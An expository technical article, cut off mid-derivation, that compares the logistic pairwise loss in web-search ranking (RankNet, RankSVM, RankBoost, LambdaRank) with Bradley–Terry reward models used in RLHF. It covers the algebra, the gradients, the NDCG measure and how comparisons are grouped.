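# Pairwise ranking losses in web search and in reward models trained on human preferences

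## Ranking search results and scoring language-model answers

A pairwise ranking loss is a formula for training a program to score items when people have recorded only which of two items is better. The loss is large when the program gives the worse item of a pair the higher score, and it shrinks as the better item's score rises relative to the other's. Training adjusts the program to reduce the total loss over many pairs. Search-engine researchers developed such losses in the early 2000s to rank web pages. From 2017 on, researchers who wanted AI systems to act on human wishes used losses of the same form, and developers of many leading language models (the text-generating programs behind products such as ChatGPT) now rely on them for part of the training.

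Both fields train a *scorer*, a function that gives one number to an item in its context. In search, the item is a document and the context is a user's query. With language models, the item is an answer and the context is the prompt it responds to. A scorer for answers is called a *reward model*. It is most often trained with a loss that is a logistic function of the difference between two scores. A team at Microsoft published this loss for web search in 2005 under the name RankNet.

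### From graded documents to a ranked page

Search engines traditionally ordered pages with a hand-designed formula such as BM25, which scores how well a page's words match the query. Chapelle and Chang (2011), in *Yahoo! Learning to Rank Challenge Overview*, describe learning to rank, which replaced such formulas with programs that learn the ordering from examples people have judged.

The data behind RankNet are typical. In *Learning to Rank using Gradient Descent*, Burges, Shaked and colleagues (2005) used 17,004 queries from the English-language US market of a commercial search engine, each with up to 1,000 documents that a simpler ranker had returned. Assessors graded some of the documents from 1 (poor match) to 5 (excellent match). The scorer received only 569 numbers, or features, for each combination of query and document. Many of these features were counts that engineers had extracted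 from the title, the body, the web address and the text of links pointing to the page.

Grades are converted into pairs by matching each document with every lower-graded document for the same query. Three documents graded 5, 3 and 1 give three pairs, while grades of 5, 3 and 3 give only two, because documents with equal grades are not paired. Burges and colleagues had a training set of 384,314 documents for 11,336 queries, which yielded 3,464,289 pairs, or about 300 per query. The set included randomly chosen ungraded documents, which the team added as examples of low relevance because the assessors had concentrated on top-ranked results and even a "poor" document was sometimes quite relevant.

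Yahoo used much the same method a few years later. Professional editors placed each document in one of five classes from "bad" to "perfect", following written guidelines meant to reduce disagreement among them. They judged an average of 24 documents per query, which Yahoo took from the top five results of several search engines. Chapelle and Chang list features that include measures of how other sites link to a page, how fresh it is and how often users click on it.

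Preferences can also come from clicks instead of editors. *Learning to Rank* (2014), a set of lecture slides from the Max Planck Institute for Informatics, gives rules for inferring them. Under one rule, a user who skips a result and clicks one further down prefers the clicked result to the skipped one. According to the slides, preferences inferred this way agree moderately with explicit judgments and are less biased than measures based on clicks alone.

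Although people's judgments compare documents in pairs, the trained function scores each new document separately, and the search engine sorts the documents by score. Burges and colleagues chose this design for speed, since a model that had to examine every pair of candidates would be too slow for many applications.

### Measuring a ranked list

Users look mainly at the first few results, so a mistake at the top of the list costs more than the same mistake further down. Normalized discounted cumulative gain (NDCG) is a quality measure that takes this into account. Burges, Ragno and Le, in *Learning to Rank with Nonsmooth Cost Functions*, found it well suited to web search because it handles several grades of relevance and can stop at the number of results that a user sees. The definition that Burges (2010), in *From RankNet to LambdaRank to LambdaMART*, uses has two parts:

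DCG@T = Σ (2^lᵢ − 1) / log(1 + i), summed over positions i = 1 to T

NDCG@T = DCG@T / (the highest DCG@T that any ordering of the same documents could reach)

Here lᵢ is the grade of the document in position i, on a scale from 0 to 4, and T is the number of positions counted, such as 10 for the first page of results. The numerator gives high grades far more weight than middling ones. It is 15 for grade 4, 3 for grade 2, and 0 for grade 0. The denominator discounts lower positions. Dividing by the best attainable value puts the result between 0 and 1 and cancels the base of the logarithm, so an example can use base 2.

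Suppose three documents have grades 4, 2 and 0. With base-2 logarithms, the discounts for the three positions are 1, 1.585 and 2, so the ideal order has a DCG of 15/1 + 3/1.585 + 0/2 = 16.89. If a scorer swaps the first two documents, giving the order 2, 4, 0, the DCG is 3/1 + 15/1.585 + 0/2 = 12.46 and the NDCG is 12.46/16.89 = 0.74. If it instead swaps the last two, giving the order 4, 0, 2, the DCG is 15/1 + 0/1.585 + 3/2 = 16.50 and the NDCG is 0.98. Each list has one pair in the wrong order, but the first error lowers the DCG eleven times as much as the second, partly because it occurs at the top of the list and partly because the values for grades 4 and 2 (15 and 3) are further apart than those for grades 2 and 0 (3 and 0).

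NDCG is a poor training objective, though, because it depends only on the order the scores produce. A slight change in one score usually has no effect, but NDCG jumps when two documents trade places. Gradient descent, the standard training method, improves a model by following the slope of a loss in small steps. NDCG's slope is either zero or undefined, so researchers train on a substitute loss.

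Chapelle and Chang sort the substitute losses into three families. Pointwise training fits the scorer to each document's grade separately, as in ordinary regression or classification. Pairwise training takes two documents from the same query and penalizes the scorer unless the better one scores higher. Listwise training computes a single loss from all of a query's documents together, and some versions include a smoothed form of NDCG in that loss. RankNet, RankSVM and LambdaRank are all pairwise methods. RankSVM's loss has a different shape from RankNet's, and LambdaRank weights each pair by how much NDCG would change if the two documents swapped places.

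Users see the order of search results but not their grades, so Burges and colleagues argued that a system trained to reproduce the grades is solving a harder problem than it needs to. Advocates of training on single documents objected that the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of examples. This growth is less of a problem in search than elsewhere, because pairs form only within a query and many documents share a grade. Another weakness of the pairwise approach is that a plain count of misordered pairs treats the two faulty lists in the example above as equally bad.

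In tests, learning from pairs improved on the older approach. On Yahoo's larger data set, a linear RankSVM reached an NDCG of 0.759, against 0.732 for a hand-built text-matching score. RankNet's best network reached 0.488 on its own test data, against 0.460 for the strongest of the rival methods. The two sets of figures are not comparable, because assessors had labeled only about 1% of the documents in the RankNet test set, and relevant pages without a label lowered every system's score.

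### From compared answers to a trained language model

A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of writing, but this alone does not make it answer questions helpfully. Nobody has a formula for a good answer that could serve as a training signal, but people can usually say which of two answers they prefer. Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to earn a high reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward is the output of a scorer trained on human comparisons.

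Learning rewards from human comparisons became prominent outside language. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied it to simulated robots and Atari video games. Contractors took three to five seconds to pick the better of two clips of an agent's behavior, each one to two seconds long. A neural network learned a reward function from these choices while the agent learned to maximize the predicted reward. People judged less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment, and about an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons rather than numerical scores because people found them easier to give in some domains, and comparisons were equally useful for learning.

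In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the method to GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, and called the result InstructGPT. Their three-step procedure became standard.

First, labelers from a team of about 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate those examples. This step used about 13,000 prompts.

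Second, for another 33,000 prompts, labelers ranked between four and nine of the models' answers. A ranking of four answers gives 6 pairs to compare, and a ranking of nine gives 36. The researchers then removed the last layer, which predicts text, from a model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). The modified model, called a reward model, output a single number for a prompt and an answer, and they trained it with the logistic pairwise loss.

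In the third step the language model wrote answers to some 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm named proximal policy optimization (PPO) changed the language model so that high-scoring answers became more likely. The model in training is called the *policy*. What it maximizes is, in the basic version,

r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

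where r is the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x, π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives to the answer, and π₀(y | x) is the probability under the model from the first step. The second term is a penalty for drifting away from that starting model, and β sets its strength. The penalty limits how far the policy can go in exploiting errors of the reward model.

Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to the original GPT-3's in about 85% of comparisons. They also preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

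Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* how to pursue the same objective without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Direct preference optimization (DPO) applies the same pairwise loss to the policy itself, replacing the answer's score with β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)).

RLHF now makes up a smaller share of post-training than it did in 2022. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treats it as one component alongside imitation of good answers and reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check, such as mathematics problems. According to Lambert, the most common type of reward model is still one trained on pairs of answers with a logistic loss.

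### The two settings side by side

| | Web search | RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Query | Prompt |
| Item to score | Document | Answer |
| Human judgment | Grade or click | Comparison |
| What the scorer works from | Hand-built features | Text, read by a pretrained transformer |
| End product | Sorted list | Trained policy |

A transformer is the type of neural network used in current language models, and "pretrained" means that it has already learned from a large body of text before being trained on comparisons. These networks are much larger than RankNet's, the better of which had a single hidden layer of ten units on top of its 569 features. The search engineers had put most of their knowledge of what makes a page relevant into the features, whereas a reward model draws on what its network learned about language in pretraining. The last row of the table matters more for how the loss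 is used. A search engine applies its scorer directly to the documents that users will see, while RLHF uses the scorer to train another model, which then produces answers that were not in the reward model's training data.

The main works span seventy years. The statisticians Bradley and Terry published their model of paired comparisons in 1952. Herbrich, Graepel and Obermayer introduced RankSVM around 2000, training a ranking function on pairs of examples. RankNet followed in 2005 and LambdaRank in 2006. The experiments with robots and Atari games appeared in 2017 and InstructGPT in 2022.

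By 2017, search researchers had more than a decade of experience with pairwise losses. They had dealt with hundreds of overlapping pairs from a single query, judges who disagreed, documents of equal merit, and errors that mattered at the top of a list but hardly at all at the bottom. Reward-model researchers face close counterparts of most of these problems. The shared formula does not show whether they drew on the earlier work, since both groups cite Bradley and Terry and the later one could have arrived at the loss without reading about search. Some lessons that hold for a score used only to sort documents may fail when the score becomes a reward.

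## The logistic loss on score differences in RankNet, Bradley–Terry and reward models

RankNet, the Bradley–Terry model and InstructGPT's reward model all use the same function of the difference between two scores. Each source writes the function differently, and RankNet's version also covers uncertain preferences, but a few lines of algebra show that the three match. All logarithms below are natural.

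### From RankNet's cost to the reward-model loss

Burges and colleagues start with a scorer that gives item A the score s_A and item B the score s_B. Let o = s_A − s_B. The logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and RankNet uses it to convert the difference into a predicted probability that A belongs above B:

P = σ(o) = e^o / (1 + e^o)

The training data supply a target P̄ for this probability. A target of exactly 1 or 0 is a *hard label*, meaning that the order of the two items is certain. A target in between is a *soft target*. RankNet measures the mismatch between prediction and target by cross-entropy, the usual loss for predicted probabilities:

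C = −P̄ log P − (1 − P̄) log(1 − P)

Here log P equals o − log(1 + e^o), and log(1 − P) equals −log(1 + e^o). Substituting both gives

C = −P̄·o + log(1 + e^o)

Now suppose that the assessors prefer A, so P̄ = 1. In that case o is the score gap d, the preferred item's score minus the rejected item's, and the cost becomes

C = −d + log(1 + e^d) = log((1 + e^d) / e^d) = log(1 + e^(−d))

If they prefer B, P̄ = 0 and the cost is log(1 + e^o). The gap is now d = −o, so the cost is again log(1 + e^(−d)). A program can therefore list the preferred item first in every pair and drop the target from the formula.

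The Bradley–Terry model begins with strengths instead of scores. Each item has a positive strength p, and A beats B with probability p_A/(p_A + p_B). An item of strength 3 thus beats an item of strength 1 three times out of four. Lambert derives the reward-model loss from this model by writing each strength as p = e^s, so that s can be any number:

P(A beats B) = e^(s_A) / (e^(s_A) + e^(s_B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B))) = σ(s_A − s_B)

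Statisticians fit the model by maximum likelihood, choosing the scores that make the recorded outcomes most probable. This is equivalent to minimizing the sum of the negative logarithms of those probabilities. Each comparison adds −log σ(d), which equals log(1 + e^(−d)), to the sum. For strengths of 3 and 1, the scores are 1.10 and 0, and a win by the stronger item adds −log 0.75 = 0.29.

Ouyang and colleagues write their loss as −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), averaged over the comparisons. Here r is the reward model's score, y_w is the answer the labeler preferred for prompt x, and y_l is the one the labeler rejected. The difference in scores is d, so the loss is again log(1 + e^(−d)). According to Lambert, both forms appear in the RLHF literature.

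The score gap d is the logarithm of the odds that the preferred item wins, because solving P = σ(d) for d gives d = log(P/(1 − P)). Ouyang and colleagues describe the difference between two rewards the same way. A gap of 1.5 corresponds to odds of about 4.5 to 1, or a probability of 0.82.

In his 2010 overview, Burges multiplies the score difference by a constant before applying the logistic function, whereas the InstructGPT loss has no such constant. The constant changes the scale of the scores but not the set of predictions the model can make. With a constant of 2, for example, scores half as large give the same probabilities.

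### The gradient

Gradient descent needs the slope of the loss. Differentiating log(1 + e^(−d)) with respect to d gives

−e^(−d) / (1 + e^(−d)) = −σ(−d)

Since d is the preferred score minus the rejected score, the slope is −σ(−d) with respect to the preferred score and +σ(−d) with respect to the rejected one. Training therefore pushes the preferred score up and the rejected score down with equal force. The size of the push, σ(−d), is the probability the model currently gives the wrong outcome, so it never exceeds 1. It is 0.5 when the scores are equal, 0.05 when the preferred item leads by 3, and 0.95 when it trails by 3.

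For a soft target, the slope of the loss with respect to o is σ(o) − P̄, the predicted probability minus the target. The slope is zero when the two are equal and positive when the score difference o is too large, in which case gradient descent reduces it.

A scorer has no free-standing scores to adjust, only weights that determine the score of every item. Burges and colleagues run the network on one item and store its internal values, do the same for the other item, and then change each weight w in proportion to

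σ(−d) · (∂s_preferred/∂w − ∂s_rejected/∂w)

In a linear scorer, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, the bracket is the difference between the two items' feature values. Suppose the preferred page has three query words in its title, the rejected page has one, and both contain the query words equally often in the body. The weight on title matches then rises, and the weight on body matches stays the same.

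Lambert points out that maximizing the average probability of the recorded preferences is a different objective from maximizing the average logarithm of that probability. Without the logarithm, the gradient on each score would have magnitude σ(d)·σ(−d), which is close to zero for badly misordered pairs as well as for well-ordered ones, so a scorer that started out badly wrong about a pair would hardly learn from it. At d = −5, the gradient's magnitude is 0.993 for the logistic pairwise loss and 0.007 for the version without the logarithm.

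### What the loss leaves undetermined

Adding the same constant to both scores leaves their difference d unchanged, so the loss, the gradient and the predicted probability also stay the same. For example, scores of 2.0 and 0.5 are equivalent to scores of 102.0 and 100.5. Burges and colleagues chose a cost based on differences partly so that the scorer would not have to learn a common offset, which does not affect the ranking.

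If every comparison is between items with the same query or prompt, the constant added to the scores can differ between queries or prompts. A scorer could add 10 to the score of every document for one query and subtract 3 from the score of every document for another without changing its training loss. In a linear scorer, a feature such as the number of words in the query has the same value for all the documents being compared, so it cancels out of every score difference and the loss has zero gradient with respect to that feature's weight.

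Ouyang and colleagues set the offset after training. Before reinforcement learning, they added a bias to the reward model so that the answers labelers had written received an average score of 0. Because the bias is the same for all prompts, it sets the overall level of the scores but cannot correct the levels of different prompts relative to one another.

Multiplying the scores by a constant changes the predicted probabilities. Doubling scores of 2.0 and 0.5 keeps the two items in order but widens the gap from 1.5 to 3, which raises the predicted probability from 0.82 to 0.95. The loss therefore constrains the spacing of the scores as well as their order. With hard labels, once a scorer has put every training pair in the right order, doubling all its scores always reduces the loss, so no finite set of scores minimizes it.

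### Hinge and exponential losses

Chapelle and Chang write the pairwise methods of web search as one formula, a sum over pairs of a function of the score gap. RankNet uses the logistic function derived above. The older RankSVM and RankBoost use other functions.

RankSVM's loss comes from a constrained optimization problem. Joachims, in *Optimizing Search Engines using Clickthrough Data*, wanted a linear scorer that put as many pairs as possible in the right order. Finding the best one exactly is NP-hard, which means that no efficient general method is known. He therefore required every preferred document to beat the rejected one by at least 1, allowed each pair to fall short of that gap by some amount ξ ≥ 0, and minimized

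½ w·w + C Σ ξ

where w is the vector of weights and C sets the price of the shortfalls. The smallest shortfall that satisfies the requirement for a pair is max(0, 1 − d). This is the hinge loss with a margin of 1, and it is zero once the preferred document leads by enough. The term ½ w·w keeps the weights small, since otherwise the scorer could meet any required gap simply by multiplying its weights. Joachims tested the method on a meta-search engine, which combines results from other engines. After training on a couple of hundred examples taken from clicks, it gave one group of users better results than Google did.

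*An Efficient Boosting Algorithm for Combining Preferences* (Freund, Iyer and colleagues, 2003) presents RankBoost. Boosting builds a strong predictor by adding together many weak ones, and RankBoost uses it to combine several rankings into a better one, for instance the results of different search engines or the movie rankings of different people. A slide from a University of Illinois course, *Guest Lecture for Learing to Rank*, gives RankBoost's loss as a weighted sum over pairs of exp(−d), where d is the better item's score minus the worse item's.

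If the preferred item in a pair scores 2.0 and the rejected item scores 0.5, then d = 1.5. Reversing the label makes d = −1.5. The "push" in this table is the size of the loss's slope with respect to either score.

| | Logistic | Hinge, margin 1 | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | log(1 + exp(−d)) | max(0, 1 − d) | exp(−d) |
| Loss at d = 1.5 | 0.201 | 0 | 0.223 |
| Push at d = 1.5 | 0.182 | 0 | 0.223 |
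| Loss at d = −1.5 | 1.701 | 2.5 | 4.482 |
| Push at d = −1.5 | 0.818 | 1 | 4.482 |

For the correctly ordered pair, the logistic and exponential losses are nearly equal, while the hinge loss is zero, so the pair no longer affects training. When the order is wrong and d = −5, the logistic loss is 5.0, the hinge loss 6 and the exponential loss 148, so a single badly misordered pair can dominate RankBoost's total loss. Chapelle and Chang also list GBRank, a later search method that squares the hinge loss, which gives 36 for the same pair. Burges and colleagues expected the nearly linear growth of their logistic loss to make it more robust to noisy labels than a quadratic loss.

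The losses also treat disagreement among judges differently. Suppose 80 of 100 judges prefer A to B and the scorer trains on all 100 judgments. The average logistic loss is lowest when A's score exceeds B's by log(80/20) = 1.39, the average exponential loss at half that gap, 0.69, and the average hinge loss at a gap of 1. If only 60 judges prefer A, the best gaps are 0.41 for the logistic loss and 0.20 for the exponential loss, but still 1 for the hinge loss. A scorer trained with the hinge loss can therefore learn which item most judges prefer without learning how large the majority is, whereas the gap under the logistic loss gives the size of the majority directly.

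### One number per item, or a score computed from content

The same formula can be used to estimate different things. The original Bradley–Terry model gives each item its own strength, and fitting the model means estimating those strengths. This works when there are few items and each is compared often. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives the example of a public chatbot arena, where people compare answers from competing language models. The arena had 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, so each model took part in over 26,000 on average. The aim was to score only those models, so there was no need to predict scores for models that had not yet competed.

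In the typical reward-modeling setup that Sun and colleagues describe, each answer appears in only one comparison, so N answers come with N/2 comparisons. Estimating N separate scores from random comparisons requires at least on the order of N log N comparisons. If every answer had its own parameter, training could reduce the loss indefinitely by moving the winner's score further above the loser's in each comparison. The fitted scores would also provide no information about answers that the policy generates later.

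RankNet and reward models avoid this by computing the score from the item's content. They use the same weights for every item, so training on a comparison between two answers also changes the scores of similar answers, and the models can score items that nobody has compared.

Statisticians took this step long before either field. Sun and colleagues trace it to Springall, who in 1973 made an item's score a weighted sum of its measured characteristics. Sports analysts use the same approach to estimate the ability of a team that has not played yet from facts such as its members or its funding. Fitting Springall's model amounts to ordinary logistic regression on the difference between two items' characteristics. Training a linear RankNet with hard labels amounts to the same regression, because its score gap is w·(x_preferred − x_rejected). Joachims found that training RankSVM is equivalent to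 training a standard support vector machine, a type of classifier, on the same difference vectors. In 1993 other statisticians replaced the weighted sum with flexible curves, while RankNet and reward models use neural networks.

RankNet with hard labels and a standard reward model are both Bradley–Terry regressions with a neural network as the scorer. The original 1952 model instead fits a separate score for each item. Saying that reward-model researchers "use Bradley–Terry" is accurate about the probability formula, but it leaves out the network, which makes the scores useful for new answers.

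Sun and colleagues also proved that, given enough comparisons, the reward differences estimated by such a regression approach the true ones, so the rewards themselves are correct up to an additive constant. They assumed that labelers' choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, that the true reward is a reasonably smooth function of a known numerical representation of the text, and that training comes close to the best attainable loss. Their proof covers a fairly simple network on top of that fixed representation. It gives a reason to expect the method to work with plentiful data, but no guarantee for a particular reward model whose internal representation changes during training.

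The predicted probability also has different interpretations. Sun and colleagues derive the Bradley–Terry formula for human labelers from one set of assumptions. Each answer has a fixed true value, and a labeler perceives that value plus a personal bias and chooses the answer with the larger total. If the difference between the two biases follows a logistic distribution across labelers, the probability that a randomly chosen labeler prefers A is σ(s_A − s_B). A normal distribution instead gives a model that Thurstone proposed in 1927, which has a slightly different curve. The logistic formula is therefore one possible assumption about how people disagree.

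Search data graded by editors contain no such sample of opinions, because any difference in grades becomes a target of 1. In the 2010 overview, Burges assumes that the desired order is known with certainty, and he justifies the logistic function because it is familiar from neural network training and gives good probability estimates. The number that InstructGPT's researchers could read as the odds of a labeler's choice is closer, in web search, to the scorer's confidence in an ordering, though the gradient is the same under either interpretation.

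### Soft, inconsistent and certain targets

Burges and colleagues argued that RankNet is more general than the Bradley–Terry model because it accepts a wider range of targets, including soft ones. They suggested asking several people to compare a pair and using the share of votes as the target, so eight votes out of ten for A would give P̄ = 0.8. A target of 0.5 would mean that the order of the two items is unknown or that they should rank equally.

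The standard reward-model loss has no place for P̄, but it can use the same votes. Ten separate judgments, eight for A and two for B, produce a total loss of

8 log(1 + e^(−o)) + 2 log(1 + e^o) = 10 × (−0.8·o + log(1 + e^o))

The right-hand side is ten times RankNet's cost with P̄ = 0.8. A soft target therefore summarizes repeated comparisons. The Bradley–Terry model can also handle repeated comparisons, but RankNet's form is more convenient when the uncertainty does not come from a count of votes.

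RankNet can also be trained on preferences that contradict one another. Burges gives the example of a confused judge who places page 1 above page 2, page 2 above page 3, and page 3 above page 1. No scores can satisfy all three judgments, because the three score differences around the cycle must add up to zero. Giving all three pages the same score minimizes the total loss, at 3 log 2 ≈ 2.08. A reward model trained on the same cycle of preferences among three answers would also give them equal scores.

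Burges and colleagues worked out which sets of probabilities a scorer can reproduce. If P is the probability that A belongs above B, and Q the probability that B belongs above C, then the probability that A belongs above C has to be

PQ / (1 + 2PQ − P − Q)

The rule follows because the score gap between A and C is the sum of the gap between A and B and the gap between B and C. These gaps are log odds, so adding them multiplies the odds. If P and Q are both 0.6, the odds are 1.5 to 1 for each pair and 2.25 to 1 for A over C, which is a probability of 0.69. Two probabilities of 0.8 combine to 0.94, and two of 0.5 to 0.5. In a chain of items in which each beats the next with probability 0.6, the probability that an item beats a lower one grows with the distance between them, reaching 0.88 at five places.

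Burges and colleagues also proved that the probabilities for neighboring items in any chosen order determine the probabilities for all pairs. For nine answers to one prompt, eight probabilities fix all 36. If the model is right, far fewer pairs need to be measured, but it strongly restricts the preferences it can fit. Suppose that 60% of judges prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer A to C. These preferences are not irrational, but the model implies 69% for the last pair. A scorer trained on all three figures with equal weight predicts about 57%, 57% and 63%, matching none of them.

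At the end of their derivation, Burges and colleagues mention that one could write an item's Bradley–Terry strength as a constant times e^s, the step Lambert uses to derive the reward-model loss. But they reject the assumption that such underlying strengths exist as "overly restrictive for our needs". They base this objection on rankings that are certain, and give the example of three items where A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each with probability 1.

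The example is correct but limited. A beats B with certainty only if p_A/(p_A + p_B) = 1, which requires B's strength, p_B, to be zero. B then cannot beat C with certainty.

But RankNet's formula has the same limitation. The logistic function approaches 1 as the score gap grows but never reaches it, so no finite scores give a probability of exactly 1 for any pair. Scores of 10, 5 and 0 for A, B and C give probabilities of 0.993 for A over B, 0.993 for B over C and 0.99995 for A over C. The corresponding Bradley–Terry strengths, about 22,026, 148 and 1, give exactly the same probabilities. Every set of finite scores has a matching set of positive strengths, and vice versa, so the two models can represent the same probabilities.

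The objection therefore distinguishes between targets, not between models. RankNet's developers could set a target of 1 without claiming that any scores would reproduce it, and training would keep moving the predicted probability toward 1 for as long as it ran. Maximum-likelihood fitting of a Bradley–Terry model does the same with an item that always wins. The contrast is between treating the strengths as a true description of how the data arose, which Burges and colleagues did not want to assume, and treating the formula as a convenient target for training. Their own analysis of consistent probabilities depends on "ideal" scores that reproduce the targets. If those scores are finite, this is the assumption they reject a page later.

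Target probabilities of exactly 0 or 1 also cause trouble for the combination rule, which Burges and colleagues state for all probabilities from 0 to 1 inclusive. If A is certain to beat B and B is certain to beat C, the formula correctly makes A certain to beat C. But if A and C are both certain to beat B, the formula gives 0/0 for A against C. Knowing that both are better than B does not determine which of them is better, and the rule has no finite score gaps to compare. The result holds without exception only for probabilities strictly between 0 and 1.

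### RankNet's test on web search

All of RankNet's web-search results come from training on hard labels, for which the loss is log(1 + e^(−d)), the form that reward models later used. Burges and colleagues trained on two-thirds of their queries, then used half of the rest to choose among trained versions and the other half for the final test. They took logarithms of the features that were counts and measured NDCG over the first 15 results, slightly more than most users initially see.

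"Learning to Rank using Gradient Descent" compared two versions of RankNet, a linear scorer with no hidden layer and a network with ten hidden units, with two older methods, PRank and RankProp. PRank learns a linear score and the thresholds that divide scores into grades. RankProp trains a network on single documents, alternating between fitting target values and adjusting those values to the current ranking.

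| System | Test NDCG at 15 |
|---|---|
| PRank on all products of two features | 0.327 |
| Linear PRank | 0.412 |
| Average of many PRank models | 0.454 |
| RankProp, one-layer network | 0.460 |
| RankNet, one-layer network | 0.477 |
| RankNet, two-layer network | 0.488 |

The margins of error are about ±0.01. The two-layer RankNet is clearly ahead of RankProp, but its extra layer accounts for part of the difference. The one-layer RankNet, which has the same architecture as RankProp, leads it by 0.017, and their error ranges overlap slightly. Its lead over linear PRank is clearer, at 0.477 against 0.412. Burges and colleagues concluded that training a linear scorer by gradient descent on their pairwise cost had a clear benefit over other training methods.

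The benefit of the hidden layer was less certain, because the 0.011 difference between the two RankNets was not statistically significant at the 5% level. The linear version scored 0.479 on its training queries, almost the same as on new ones, which suggested that it had learned as much as a linear scorer could. The two-layer version scored 0.500 on its training queries, so more data might have helped. The two-layer version took nearly six hours to train, compared with just over one hour for the linear version and 23 minutes for RankProp.

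In experiments with artificial data, the benefit of a larger network depended on the ranking it had to learn. When a randomly generated neural network supplied the true ranking, a two-layer RankNet trained on 12,500 examples ordered 97.7% of test pairs correctly, compared with 90.1% for a linear one. When random polynomials supplied the true ranking, both ordered about 69% correctly. The loss was the same in every case, and the difference came from the scorer's ability to represent the true ranking.

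The web-search test leaves out RankSVM and RankBoost, the methods closest to RankNet. Burges and colleagues wrote that, for lack of space, they would describe a combination of RankBoost with their own loss elsewhere. Their results support training on pairs over the older methods they tried, but are not evidence that the logistic loss ranks pages better than a hinge or exponential loss on the same score gap.

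## Grouping all comparisons from one query or prompt

RankNet's web-search data contained about 300 pairs per query, and one labeler's ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairs. These pairs overlap, since each item takes part in many of them. Researchers who write that they group such comparisons may mean any of four practices:

| Practice | Reason |
|---|---|
| Compare only items from the same query or prompt | People can judge these items against each other, and the system has to choose among them |
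| Score each item once | It saves computing time |
| Put all of a group's pairs in one update | It avoids training on the same item again and again |
| Give each group the same total weight | Groups with many items would otherwise dominate the loss |

Scoring each item only once requires a single weight update for the whole group, because an earlier update would make the stored scores out of date. A program can make a single update without reusing scores, by running both items through the network again for every pair and adding up the gradients before it changes any weight. Equal weighting works with or without either practice, since it only multiplies each pair's loss by a constant.

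### Comparisons within one prompt and across prompts

A search engine never has to rank a page about pruning roses, returned for one query, against a page about income tax, returned for another. Assessors also grade each page for a particular query, so a 5 for one query and a 3 for another do not imply that the first page should rank above the second. Comparing only pages for the same query therefore discards no information needed to rank the results.

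Reward-model researchers mostly kept the rule of comparing only answers to the same prompt. Sun and colleagues argue that the theory does not require it. A reward model scores each answer together with its prompt, so the logistic pairwise loss works just as well when the two answers respond to different prompts. Sun and colleagues also argue that comparisons across prompts give more accurate labels.

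In their model, a labeler identifies the better answer with probability σ(βΔ), where Δ is the size of the difference in true reward and β is the labeler's skill. At β = 0 the labeler guesses, and as β grows the labels become perfect. Suppose that the signed reward difference between two randomly drawn answers, multiplied by β, follows a normal distribution with mean zero. Labelers then get 67.5% of pairs right if its variance is 1, 72.5% if it is 2, 77.8% if it is 4 and 84.3% if it is 10. (Sun and colleagues attach these figures to the variance of a single answer's reward, but their formula produces them only for the variance of the difference, which is twice as large.)

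Some prompts tend to get better answers than others. If the average reward varies between prompts as much as the reward varies among answers to one prompt, drawing the two answers from different prompts doubles the variance of the difference. In the example, this would raise accuracy from 67.5% to 72.5%. Sun and colleagues prove more generally that labels for pairs from different prompts are on average at least as accurate as labels for pairs from one prompt. Their proof applies if the distribution of rewards is symmetric, single-peaked and the same shape for every prompt, and if the labeler's accuracy rises with Δ at a diminishing rate.

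The proof assumes that accuracy depends only on the reward difference, which is doubtful for people. They can check two explanations of photosynthesis for the same facts, but to compare an explanation of photosynthesis with a limerick, they first have to find a common standard. If this difficulty lowers β by 29%, it cancels the whole gain in the example, because the variance depends on β².

Another result in the same paper suggests a drawback to comparing answers across prompts. Sun and colleagues bound the error in the estimated reward difference, and the bound grows as the preference probability approaches 0 or 1. They conclude that comparisons should be between answers relatively close in reward. Comparing across prompts makes the typical difference larger, so the labels are more often right, but each one may give less precise information about the size of the difference.

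A comparison between answers to different prompts may not be useful even when its label is correct. If a fine answer to an easy question beats a poor answer to an impossible one, much of what the scorer learns is that the first question is easier. The policy cannot choose its prompt, so it gains little from this. However, comparisons across prompts can set the level of one prompt's scores relative to another's, which the loss leaves open when every pair shares a prompt. Sun and colleagues cite RPO, a 2024 compromise that compares answers to identical and similar questions and weights the comparisons by how similar the responses are.

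Search and RLHF practice both compare only items that share a query or prompt. For sorting documents, the case for this rule is nearly conclusive. For reward models, it is a reasonable default because people judge responses to the same prompt more reliably, but it could change if a labeler, human or machine, could compare responses to different prompts just as reliably.

### Scoring each item once

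In 2005, RankNet's developers ran both documents through the network for every pair. A year later, in the paper that introduced LambdaRank, Burges and colleagues showed that rearranging the calculation avoided most of this computation.

Take one query and the set of its pairs (i, j) in which document i has the higher grade. If L is the sum of the logistic pairwise losses for these pairs, its slope with respect to a weight w is

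∂L/∂w = Σ −σ(sⱼ − sᵢ) · (∂sᵢ/∂w − ∂sⱼ/∂w), summed over the pairs

The expensive parts are the terms ∂sᵢ/∂w, which require a backward pass through the network. But ∂sᵢ/∂w is the same in every pair that contains document i. Collecting everything that multiplies it gives

∂L/∂w = −Σ λᵢ · ∂sᵢ/∂w, summed over the documents

λᵢ = Σ σ(sⱼ − sᵢ) over the documents that i should beat − Σ σ(sᵢ − sⱼ) over the documents that should beat i

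The number λᵢ is the net push on document i's score from all its pairs. Suppose that A should rank above B and B above C, and that the current scores are 1, 2 and 0. The pair A–B is in the wrong order and pushes with strength σ(1) = 0.731. The pair A–C pushes with σ(−1) = 0.269, and the pair B–C with σ(−2) = 0.119. Adding them up for each document gives

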